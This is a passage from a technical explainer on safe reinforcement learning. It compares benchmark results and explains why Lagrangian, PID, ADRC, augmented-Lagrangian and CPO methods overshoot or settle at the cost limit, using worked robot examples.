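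On a few tasks the limit may not bind. Unconstrained PPO finished at a cost of 15.0 on the easiest version of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged walker has to step around hazard zones, and 20.2 on the easiest version of Humanoid Height. Theory predicts that constrained agents will finish close to unconstrained ones when the limit doesn't bind, and on Walker Pathway PPOLag and P3O did, at costs of 16.6 and 16.2 and with slightly more reward than PPO.

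The results on Humanoid Height are less straightforward. PPO earned a reward of 5,230 while staying within the cost limit, and PPOLag earned 2,793 at a cost of 6.4. The best policy within the limit must therefore earn at least 5,230, well above PPOLag's reward. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on this task, so the limit may still constrain a more capable agent. PPO may not have found the riskier behavior that earns more reward.

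Agents also leave budget unused on hard tasks because they haven't learned how to use it. On the hardest version of Walker Pathway, PPOLag finished with a cost of 14.8 and a reward of 2,076, compared with 36.7 and 11,025 for PPO. Tomilin and colleagues call the constrained policies on this task overly conservative. When they trained agents with PPO first and added the constraint later, the agents used more of the budget and performed better.

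In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the ground. All five constrained algorithms finished with costs between 1.1 and 1.6 and essentially no reward. The robot had probably kept its cost low by learning not to walk at all, so an agent that was better at the task might well have a higher cost.

### Why OmniSafe's results are looser

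One likely reason is that OmniSafe's final costs are averages over few episodes. With Safety-Gymnasium's default cost, every navigation episode has a whole-number cost. For the eight algorithms in the table that do not use a PID controller, all 64 navigation averages are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each came from 50 episodes. OmniSafe's script uses five seeds, so the arithmetic suggests ten test episodes per seed. CRAX's main results use 128 test episodes for each of ten seeds, or 1,280 in all.

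The timing of the test matters too. An agent's cost can swing above and below the limit during training, so a test of the final policy may catch it at a high or a low point. Belouadah and colleagues reran the standard algorithms in OmniSafe and averaged the cost over the last 100 epochs, or rounds of training, across five seeds. They used an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values. PPO-Lagrangian's costs on the five velocity tasks they tested look very different from the older figures:

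| Velocity task | OmniSafe | SafePO | Belouadah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.1 | 5.4 | 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.4 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 14.0 | 22.3 | 22.6 |
| Humanoid | 5.9 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| Swimmer | 28.0 | 27.7 | 30.5 |

On their four navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's costs were between 22.0 and 26.8, and the mean over all nine tasks was 25.1. So for this algorithm, a final cost of 3.4 is more plausibly a low point in a cycle than a level where the agent had settled. The comparison is imperfect, because PPO-Lagrangian's reward on HalfCheetah was 1,841 in the rerun and 2,946 in OmniSafe's own results, so the runs must have differed in more than the averaging.

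Training length is a weaker explanation for the low velocity costs. When Tomilin and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on Ant with default settings and ten seeds, its cost was already oscillating around 25 in runs of only 2 million steps. In their own benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid Velocity still finished between 12.0 and 14.5 after 500 million steps.

Longer training may matter more for navigation. Many of OmniSafe's navigation agents earned little reward and still exceeded the cost limit, which suggests that they had not yet learned to steer reliably around hazards. There were also few chances to adjust the multiplier that penalizes cost. SafePO updates it once per epoch, and Ji and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per epoch, so a run of 10 million steps allows only about 500 updates. CRAX's longer runs may have helped in both respects, but its tasks and cost signal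 also differ. Its cost grows with depth inside a hazard, which gives the agent a smoother quantity to control, and no published experiment separates that effect from the effect of longer training.

Small differences between results may not be meaningful when each result is averaged over only a few seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 22 percent either side of the mean, averaged over tasks, algorithms and both reward and cost. If OmniSafe's costs were about that uncertain, a cost of 21 or 29 would be hard to distinguish from 25, but a cost of 49 would not.

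Even with more careful averaging, some algorithms stay below the limit on velocity tasks. Belouadah and colleagues report that EPO, a penalty method, had costs of 24.2 to 25.2 on navigation tasks but only 10.9 to 19.2 on velocity tasks. Their own method, CSPO, finished with a cost of 7.1 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and still earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which finished with a cost of 22.6. Averaging therefore does not explain all of the slack on velocity tasks, which fits the fact that an extra unsafe step is worth little.

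Noise can't explain the high navigation costs either. If every agent's true average were at the limit of 25, measurement error would put some results above it and some below. Most small samples would average slightly below 25, because a few very high-cost episodes can pull up the true average. Yet four fifths of OmniSafe's navigation results are above the limit.

CPO is especially consistent in exceeding the cost limit. Ji and colleagues compared three teams' implementations of it on the level-1 Goal and Button tasks with the Point and Car robots. All twelve results were above the limit, at 1.10 to 3.65 times its value. TRPO-Lagrangian, in implementations from the same three sources, ranged from 0.63 to 1.29 times the limit. In the rerun by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO's average cost on the navigation tasks was also between 25.0 and 33.3, so its excess on these tasks is very unlikely to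 come from one library or one unlucky set of test episodes.

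## Why Lagrange multipliers overshoot and oscillate, and what PID control changes

During PPO-Lagrangian training, an agent's average cost often rises past the cost limit (an overshoot), then drops below it, and may keep oscillating for much of the run. The oscillations come from the rule that updates the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty the algorithm applies to each unsafe step. A better rule can reduce them, but the cost still settles at the limit.

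### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Each iteration begins with a batch of experience. The current policy controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, for example 20,000, or 20 full episodes. The algorithm averages the episode costs in the batch to estimate J_C, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

K_I is the multiplier's learning rate. If K_I is 0.01 and the limit d is 25, a batch averaging 35 unsafe steps per episode raises λ by 0.1, and a batch averaging 15 lowers it by 0.1. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative λ would reward the robot for unsafe steps.

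To update the policy, the algorithm then uses two neural networks, one that predicts future reward from each state and one that predicts future cost. It compares these predictions with what happened and gives each action two scores, one for how much more reward it brought than expected and one for how much more cost. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost score from the reward score, and PPO makes actions with a high combined score more likely. PPO's clip limits how far one batch can move the policy.

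Stooke and colleagues use separate networks for reward and cost because λ can change quickly, and a single network trained on reward minus λ times cost would be out of date after every change. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause oversized policy updates. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, for example, cost has 90 percent of the weight.

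An iteration takes one step on the multiplier and one on the policy, without finding the best policy for the current multiplier. Each update responds to conditions that the other is changing. Proofs that such methods converge usually assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, this means the agent may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

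### A price that adds up past violations

As long as λ stays above zero, repeating the update many times gives

λ = λ_0 + K_I × (sum of all past values of J_C − d)

where λ_0 is the starting value. The price therefore depends on the whole history of violations, and the latest one is only a small part of it. Control engineers call this integral control, because the controller responds to the accumulated error.

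Suppose an agent's cost has been above the limit of 25 for 50 iterations and has just come back down to 25. The accumulated excess is at its highest, so λ is too, and the large penalty keeps pushing the cost down. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. By the time λ is low enough for the agent to take more shortcuts again, the agent has become too cautious.

The multiplier therefore peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, well after the cost has peaked. In a regular oscillation, the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues show this phase shift in a run on DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, and describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

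John Platt and Alan Barr had worked out the mathematics in 1988. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f for the loss (the negative of the reward) and g for J_C − d. If training runs continuously instead of in steps, then

x' = −∇f − λ∇g  and  λ' = αg

where a prime marks a rate of change, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x, and α plays the role of K_I. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

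x'' + A x' + α g ∇g = 0,  with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the parameters toward the point where the cost equals the limit. The middle term is the friction, or damping, and its strength depends on A, which measures how sharply the loss and the constraint curve. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, so there is friction in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. If the friction is weak, the system can swing past that point many times before settling.

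### The shortcut robot in motion

In the earlier example of the robot with one shortcut, the average episode cost is 100p if the robot takes the shortcut with probability p. Under a cost limit of 25, the best choice is p = 0.25, and the optimal multiplier is λ* = 0.1.

Now let the robot learn p. At a price of λ, a small increase in p changes the Lagrangian at a rate of 10 − 100λ. Suppose each iteration moves p by 0.01 times this amount, and K_I is 0.0001. Then

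p' = 0.01(10 − 100λ) = 0.1 − λ

λ' = 0.0001(100p − 25) = 0.01(p − 0.25)

Combining the two gives p'' = −0.01(p − 0.25), a spring with no friction. Its period is 2π/√0.01, or about 63 iterations. If the robot starts with the right policy but a price slightly too low, at λ = 0.09, one cycle looks like this:

| Iteration | p | Average episode cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 35 | 0.10 |
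| 31 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 47 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.09 |

At iteration 16, λ is exactly right, but the cost is at its highest. Because the cost is still above the limit, λ keeps rising until iteration 31, and by then the robot is becoming too cautious. The cycle then repeats indefinitely.

There is no friction because reward and cost are both linear in p, which makes A zero. Diminishing returns would add friction. If the reward were 10 + 15p − 10p², for example, each further increase in p would be worth less than the one before, but the best policy and the right multiplier would not change. The equation would become p'' + 0.2p' + 0.01(p − 0.25) = 0, which has critical damping, the least friction that prevents oscillation. An arena whose shortcuts vary in value should provide some friction, but not necessarily enough to prevent oscillation.

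Over a full cycle, the undamped robot's cost averages exactly 25, although half of its policies break the limit. Averages over training can therefore hide violations. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their cost rate, which can be the same for a run with large swings as for a steady one.

A larger K_I acts like a stiffer spring. Raising K_I fourfold, to 0.0004, halves the period to about 31 iterations. From the same starting point, it also halves the swing, so the cost moves between 20 and 30. But a large K_I causes other problems when the cost measurements are noisy.

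### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues instead add two terms to the update. The result is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used designs in engineering. After each batch, the algorithm computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running total of violations and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. K_P, K_I and K_D are their respective weights. If K_P and K_D are zero, the method is ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

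The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the violation happening now. It raises the price as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and starts lowering it as soon as the cost begins to fall, without waiting for the total to shrink. In Platt and Barr's equation, it adds a matrix to A that can increase the friction but never reduce it. For the shortcut robot the equation becomes

p'' + 100K_P p' + 0.01(p − 0.25) = 0

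and K_P = 0.002 gives critical damping. Starting again from p = 0.25 and a price of 0.09, the cost peaks just under 29 after about ten iterations and then slides back to 25. Without the proportional term it reached 35 and kept oscillating.

The integral term, K_I I, supplies the multiplier once the system has settled. With K_P = 0.002 and no integral term, the robot's cost would settle at 75. This is because p stops changing only when the multiplier is 0.1, and the proportional term alone produces that value only when the cost is 50 above the limit. The running total I can hold the multiplier at 0.1 with no violation. It also can't go below zero, so a long safe period doesn't build up a negative total that would delay the response to the next violation.

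The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. With K_D = 0.005, the shortcut robot's cost would climb about a third more slowly. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't slow a correction. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

The proportional and derivative terms also respond to noise in the measured cost, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both signals. Each new measurement has a weight of 5 percent in the proportional term and 10 percent in the derivative term, which compares costs 15 iterations apart. The controller therefore responds faster than a running total would, but not instantly.

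### What PID control did in Safety Gym

With the ordinary Lagrangian update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations, or overshoots that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. On DoggoButton1, they trained agents with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, both cost and reward oscillated. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits while keeping the reward high.

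They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. Under integral control alone, a larger K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, as the spring equation predicts, but the largest values reduced the reward. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations shrank to the level of background noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high until K_I approached 0.1. With proportional control, the usable range of K_I therefore spanned nearly three orders of magnitude.

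"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" measures safety during training by summing the amounts by which each iteration's average cost exceeded the limit. Unlike an overall average, this sum does not let iterations below the limit offset those above it. Proportional control reached combinations of high final reward and low summed violations that no value of the integral gain K_I achieved alone. It also reduced the summed violations on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Each data point averages only four runs, but the pattern held across all three types of robot.

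On DoggoButton1, the agent lost reward at K_I = 0.1 because the cost's weight in the objective, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes. When the weight was near 1, the agent learned almost nothing about reward, and when it was near 0, almost nothing about cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could improve its reward in every iteration.

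Sampling noise makes this worse. For the shortcut robot, with K_I = 0.1, the standard error of about 8 in a 30-episode batch would move λ by 0.8 in one iteration, which is eight times the correct value of λ.

Derivative control removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1, with or without a proportional term. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit from below. Stooke and colleagues consider this slower approach useful for systems that learn while in operation, because it gives human monitors more time to intervene.

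### The limit is a setpoint

PID control gives the agent no reason to stay below the limit, because the update rule makes the limit a setpoint. If the cost has stopped changing, the derivative term is zero. If the running total is positive and has also stopped changing, Δ must be zero, so J_C equals d. K_P, K_I and K_D affect how the cost approaches the limit, but not where it settles.

An agent can't keep its cost below the limit indefinitely either, if unsafe steps earn it extra reward. While its cost is below the limit of 25, the running total shrinks, and if the cost stays there, λ eventually falls to zero. The agent then learns from reward alone, which pushes the cost back up.

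Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 after 5 million steps and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The agents' cost followed the limit upward, and derivative control made it rise more gradually and overshoot less. This was better control, but the agents still became less safe because the new limit allowed it.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of limits with the ordinary update in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the Point robot on the Circle, Goal, Button and Push tasks with cost limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost approached the limit in every case, and tighter limits generally reduced reward.

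PID control can't eliminate violations during training either, if the running total starts at zero and the limit binds. The total has to reach λ*/K_I to keep the multiplier at λ*, and only costs above the limit raise the total. For the shortcut robot, λ*/K_I is 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, so the robot must accumulate at least 1,000 units of violation, for example 20 iterations at 50 above the limit, whatever the values of K_P and K_D. Better control can spread these violations over more iterations and avoid adding to them. Starting the integral term at 0.09 would cut the minimum to 100, but choosing that value requires knowing roughly what λ* is in advance.

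### How hard λ* is to find

The correct multiplier, λ*, depends on the scale of the reward. If the shortcut robot earned 100 and 200 instead of 10 and 20, λ* would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the controller's gains would also have to be ten times larger to produce the same behavior. Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost term in each policy update to match the size of the reward term. They tested this on PointGoal1 by multiplying all rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The rescaling made training almost identical in the three cases, which had differed greatly without it.

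Spoor and colleagues used the same rescaling and still found that λ* varied widely between tasks. They trained agents with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per value, and took λ* to be the value at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit. Cost and reward were highly sensitive to λ, and λ* followed no pattern that would help a designer guess it. It rose with task difficulty across Circle, Goal and Button, but fell on Push, which they considered the hardest of the four.

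Automatic updates usually did at least as well as this carefully chosen constant. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the ordinary update matched the fixed λ* on Circle and Goal and outperformed it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the course of training. A fixed multiplier applies in full from the first iteration, when the agent can barely do the task, while an adaptive multiplier changes as the agent improves.

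The expanded version, from March 2026, adds four velocity tasks and compares each method at two cost limits. With a limit of 25, agents trained at the fixed λ* finished the velocity tasks with average costs between 0.5 and 6.3, compared with 16.8 to 29.8 for those trained with automatic updates. On Ant Velocity, the fixed λ* produced an average reward of −2,602, with very large variation between seeds, while both automatic methods achieved more than 3,300. Smoothing errors in the estimate of λ* probably explain some of the misses. But even the exact λ* may not lead to the best permitted policy, as the shortcut robot's indifference at λ = 0.1 illustrates.

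### Did PID control fail to replicate?

Spoor and colleagues are less enthusiastic about PID control than Stooke and colleagues were. In the first version of their paper, PID made λ much steadier on all four tasks, but the cost remained unstable near the limit under both methods. They concluded that PID shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it. In the expanded version, no method was consistently best across tasks, or even across the two limits on the same task. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, none of the three methods met the limit on average.

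However, they tested only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term only counts the latest violation one extra time. On the shortcut robot, this setting would provide a twentieth of critical damping, and each swing would still be 73 percent as large as the one before. Stooke and colleagues' most successful runs used a K_P hundreds or thousands of times larger than K_I. The steadier λ in the newer study may therefore come more from a slow integral term than from proportional damping.

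The study is good evidence that PID control doesn't work well with arbitrary gains. It is much weaker evidence about a well-tuned controller, and Spoor and colleagues call for testing a wider range of settings.

They also question how much violations during training matter in a simulator, where a designer could save the best policy that appears and deploy only that one. The swings would then waste computing time but harm nobody. This argument doesn't apply to a robot that learns in the real world. Even in a simulator, the designer would have to check the saved policy on fresh episodes, because picking the best of many noisy measurements tends to favor policies that were lucky.

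### Choosing more than one limit

The expanded study also measured how much reward each level of cost allows. On PointCircle1, reward fell steeply as cost dropped below about 20 but rose little above that level. On PointButton1, reward changed more evenly with cost. A limit of 25 can therefore be demanding on one task and lenient on another.

On Hopper Velocity, the curve was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit, so its curve can't steepen again after flattening. The second steep stretch more likely reflects what PPO was able to learn, or noise between seeds.

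Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5 and 400 for most velocity tasks. The conventional limit of 25 isn't on their list for any of the eight tasks.

Results also varied so much between seeds that a method could meet the limit on average while some of its runs broke it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A stricter limit is the most direct way to get a margin with a method that treats the limit as a setpoint.

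### Adjusting the policy's learning rate

The policy's learning rate is another source of instability. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the best rate depends on λ. On a task where a simulated car has to drive fast, a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when they fixed λ at 1, and the reverse was true at λ = 5. When λ is larger, the Lagrangian changes more sharply as the policy moves, so smaller steps are more stable.

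Their method keeps the PID update for λ and sets the policy's learning rate to H_1/(λ + H_2), for constants H_1 and H_2. A second version divides by the square of a similar sum. They tested both in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a separate benchmark, with a cost limit of 10. On two circle tasks the adaptive rates outperformed every constant rate they tried, and on two running tasks they roughly matched the best constant rate.

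Adaptive learning rates mainly improved reward. On the car task, Chen and colleagues scaled each method's learning rate to eight levels, from a fifth of its standard value to four times that value. The average reward was 514 with constant rates and about 530 with each adaptive version, and it also varied less with the adaptive versions. The average cost stayed below 10 at five of the eight levels with constant rates, four with the first adaptive version and five with the second.

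They also prove that, in the long run, the average cost over all iterations stays within the limit. The proof assumes a strongly convex problem, which reinforcement learning generally isn't. Even where the guarantee holds, the cost can swing widely. The undamped shortcut robot's cost moves between 15 and 35 forever, yet its long-run average stays within the limit.

### Giving the controller a moving target

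Another way to avoid a harsh correction is to tighten the limit gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller follows a temporary target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to d. It also continually estimates the combined effect of everything else that changes the cost, such as noise and policy updates, and adjusts λ to compensate. Ordinary Lagrangian and PID updates are special cases of this method.

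The OmniSafe tests included a Goal task with the Racecar robot. With PPO, the cost exceeded the limit during 81 percent of training under the ordinary update, 72 percent under PID and 47 percent under ADRC. With TRPO, the figures were 64, 49 and 34 percent. With TD3, which learns from stored experience, they were 75, 73 and 71 percent, so PID and ADRC made little difference. The PPO results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

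ADRC still needs tuning. The PPO agent's share of training in violation ranged from 33 to 63 percent, depending on how quickly the temporary target approached the limit. All of these were better than PID's 79 percent in the same comparison. The temporary target also ends at the limit, d, so ADRC changes how the target reaches the limit but not the final target.

### A quadratic penalty, and a price for every state

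The augmented Lagrangian, an older way to add damping, leaves the multiplier's update unchanged and adds to the policy's objective a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. If the shortcut robot's loss includes (c/2)(J_C − d)², where c is a constant, the effective multiplier becomes λ + c(J_C − d). The added term works like proportional control, and c = 0.002 again gives critical damping. The two methods differ in more complicated problems. Stooke and colleagues note that the quadratic penalty also introduces the constraint's curvature, which doesn't always help the system settle.

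*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the harder problem of keeping the agent safe from every starting state, which requires a separate multiplier for each one. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to predict the multiplier from the state. Raising the multiplier near a hazard can then also raise it in safe places nearby. Once the agent stops visiting the hazard, further training can erase the high multiplier there, even though the hazard is as dangerous as before.

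Their method, ALaM, first updates the policy with a quadratic penalty, so that the policy responds to a violation before the network has caught up. For each state x it then computes a target price,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the expected discounted future cost from that state and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The network learns to predict this target, in the same way that a network learns to predict labels. The usual method only nudges the network's parameters up or down according to the violation, which can change the prices of other states in unintended ways.

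The ALaM experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, and all the Lagrangian methods were built on SAC. The ordinary Lagrangian method and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the swings but often lost reward, while ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost. Keeping the quadratic penalty but restoring the usual network update increased the oscillations, so the penalty alone was not enough. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also found that an augmented Lagrangian steadied the multiplier, for policies that generate actions with a diffusion model.

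Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that ALaM converges to the best permitted policy, but the proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one, and these assumptions do not hold in general. They also cite Spoor and colleagues for the claim that PID control often fails to outperform the ordinary update, but that experiment used a single PID setting, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

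ALaM's constraint is also much tighter than the usual one. By default, it allows a discounted future cost of 0.1 from each state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is unsafe at a steady rate would reach this limit with one unsafe step per 1,000, whereas the conventional limit allows 25. A low final cost under ALaM would therefore reflect the stricter limit as well as the steadier multiplier.

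## How trust-region and penalty methods behave near the limit

PPO-Lagrangian increases the penalty on cost after a violation. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts the cost that each policy update would produce and rejects updates that would exceed the limit. Penalty methods penalize cost by a preset rule. If unsafe steps earn reward, most of these methods still bring the agent's cost up to the limit, and on navigation tasks CPO often finishes above it.

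### One CPO update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, including the early ones. The difficulty is that nobody can measure a new policy's cost until it has controlled the robot. CPO therefore predicts the cost from the latest batch of experience. If π_k is the current policy, the predicted cost of a new policy π is

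J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A_C(s, a) is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than π_k's usual behavior there, and γ is the discount factor. The average E is over the states π_k visits and the actions π would take in them.

This prediction does not account for the new states that a new policy leads the robot to. The error is small if the policy changes little, so CPO restricts each update to a trust region. It measures the change in action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and keeps the average divergence below a small number, δ.

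A neural network has thousands of parameters, which makes even this problem hard to solve exactly. CPO therefore replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations. For a change x in the parameters, it solves

maximize gᵀx  subject to  c + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_C(π_k) − d is the current violation, and the matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

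x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb)

η is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, and λ is the weight of the penalty for cost, as in the Lagrangian. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, CPO computes λ from scratch at every update and keeps no running total of past violations.

The approximations may be poor over the full step, so CPO runs a backtracking line search, which tests the step on the batch and shortens it until it passes. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the step must pass checks on both reward and cost.

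Sometimes the agent is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring the predicted cost down to d. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step, the one that lowers cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b

A line search follows this step too.

### Why the update lands on the limit

A policy with only two parameters can be drawn as a point on a map, with the trust region as a circle of radius 1 around the current policy. In this example, moving one unit east raises the cost by 10 and moving north leaves it unchanged, so the cost limit of 25 is a north–south line. Reward rises by 1 for each unit moved north or east, so without the cost limit the best step is northeast.

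| Current cost | Step (east, north) | Predicted cost | Change in reward | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71, 0.71 | 12.1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50, 0.87 | 25 | +1.37 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0, 1 | 25 | +1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 | −0.50, 0.87 | 25 | +0.37 | 0.16 |
| 40 | −1, 0 | 30 | −1.00 | recovery |

Starting from a cost of 5, the circle doesn't reach the line, so the limit has no effect on the update. Starting from 20, the northeast step would cross the line, and the best permitted point is where the line cuts the circle. A point short of the line can't be the best, because moving it slightly toward the unrestricted optimum would raise the reward without leaving the circle or crossing the line. Therefore, whenever the limit restricts an update, the predicted cost of the new policy is exactly d.

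An agent that starts at 5 would move to about 12, then 19, then 25, and then north along the line. Nothing in the update slows the agent as it approaches the line or pushes it back once it arrives. The multiplier λ depends only on the current violation, much like the proportional term in a PID controller.

In the simpler of Achiam and colleagues' own tests, CPO's cost settled almost exactly at the limit, as the geometry predicts. These tests were Point-Circle, with a limit of 5, and Point-Gather, in which the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, with a limit of 0.1. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. On Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method's cost looked acceptable until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough.

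### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues also proved how far one update can overshoot. If the update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before the straight-line approximations, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The last term is the largest possible violation. It grows with δ, because a bigger change in the policy makes the prediction less reliable. It also grows steeply as γ approaches 1, because a small change in behavior can then affect costs far into the future. ε is the largest absolute value that the average cost score of the new policy's actions takes in any state.

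The bound is very loose in practice. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the last term about 5,600 × ε. If, in one state near a hazard, the new policy is 5 percentage points more likely to take an action that adds 10 unsafe steps, then ε is at least 0.5 and the bound allows a violation of about 2,800. With a 0/1 cost and this discount, the total discounted cost can never exceed 200, so the bound rules out nothing. Cutting the last term tenfold requires a δ one hundred times smaller.

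"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives a stricter update, which adds the possible error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the cost limit d. In theory, this update never breaks the limit if the first policy complies. The paper doesn't use it because its steps would be too small.

To guard against exceeding the limit, "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) increases each step's cost by the probability, according to a learned model, that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, and then constrains this higher cost. This nearly canceled out CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it.

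### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues tested CPO against two Lagrangian methods in all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three random seeds each. CPO did worse, and Achiam, who invented it, was a co-author of the study. The scores below are relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 on each measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 |
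| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The violation score is an algorithm's excess cost over the limit of 25 divided by PPO's excess, with algorithms below the limit scored as zero. CPO's score of 0.593 means that its excess was about 59 percent of PPO's. In an environment where PPO finished at a cost of 125, CPO would finish at about 84 and the Lagrangian methods at roughly 27 or 28.

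CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods largely because it took more unsafe steps. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rules, any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below any agent that satisfies it, whatever their rewards. The extra violations did not always bring much reward. With the four-legged Doggo, CPO's violation was 1.065 and its return 0.552, so it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO while earning about half the reward. With the Point and Car robots, its violation was about 0.36.

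Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation errors in CPO and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks in the 2017 paper. They acknowledge that their result contradicts that paper. The contradiction is especially clear in the comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian, which also uses a trust region and differs from CPO mainly in how it weights cost against reward. The 2017 paper made nearly the same comparison and found that CPO performed better.

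The two tests also differed in other ways. Ray and colleagues left out the inflated cost, tuned each algorithm by hand and warned that their results don't show any algorithm at its best. Leaving out the inflated cost probably explains only part of the gap, since CPO did well without it in 2017. Tuning may matter more. In the 2017 experiments with the more complex robots, CPO took unsafe steps until Achiam and colleagues changed how they estimated the cost scores. The original estimates greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, which leads CPO to make corrections that are too small.

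CPO probably did worse than Lagrangian methods because it doesn't carry past constraint violations into later updates. Approximation errors alone don't explain the difference, since both rely on similar estimates. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and every update raises the true cost by 3 more than predicted. Starting at 25, CPO tries to stay at the limit but ends up at 28. The next update targets 25 and ends up at 28 again. The line search can't detect the error because it uses the same batch as the prediction. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising while the average cost stayed above 25, until it offset the error.

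This explanation requires CPO's errors to be biased toward underestimating cost. There is reason to expect that bias, because CPO picks the most rewarding step among those that appear to satisfy the constraint on a single batch, which favors steps whose cost the batch underestimates. Ray and colleagues didn't test this idea, but it would explain why cost stays above the limit to the end of training.

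Achiam (2021) recalls in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted the work on PID Lagrangian methods.

### PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP

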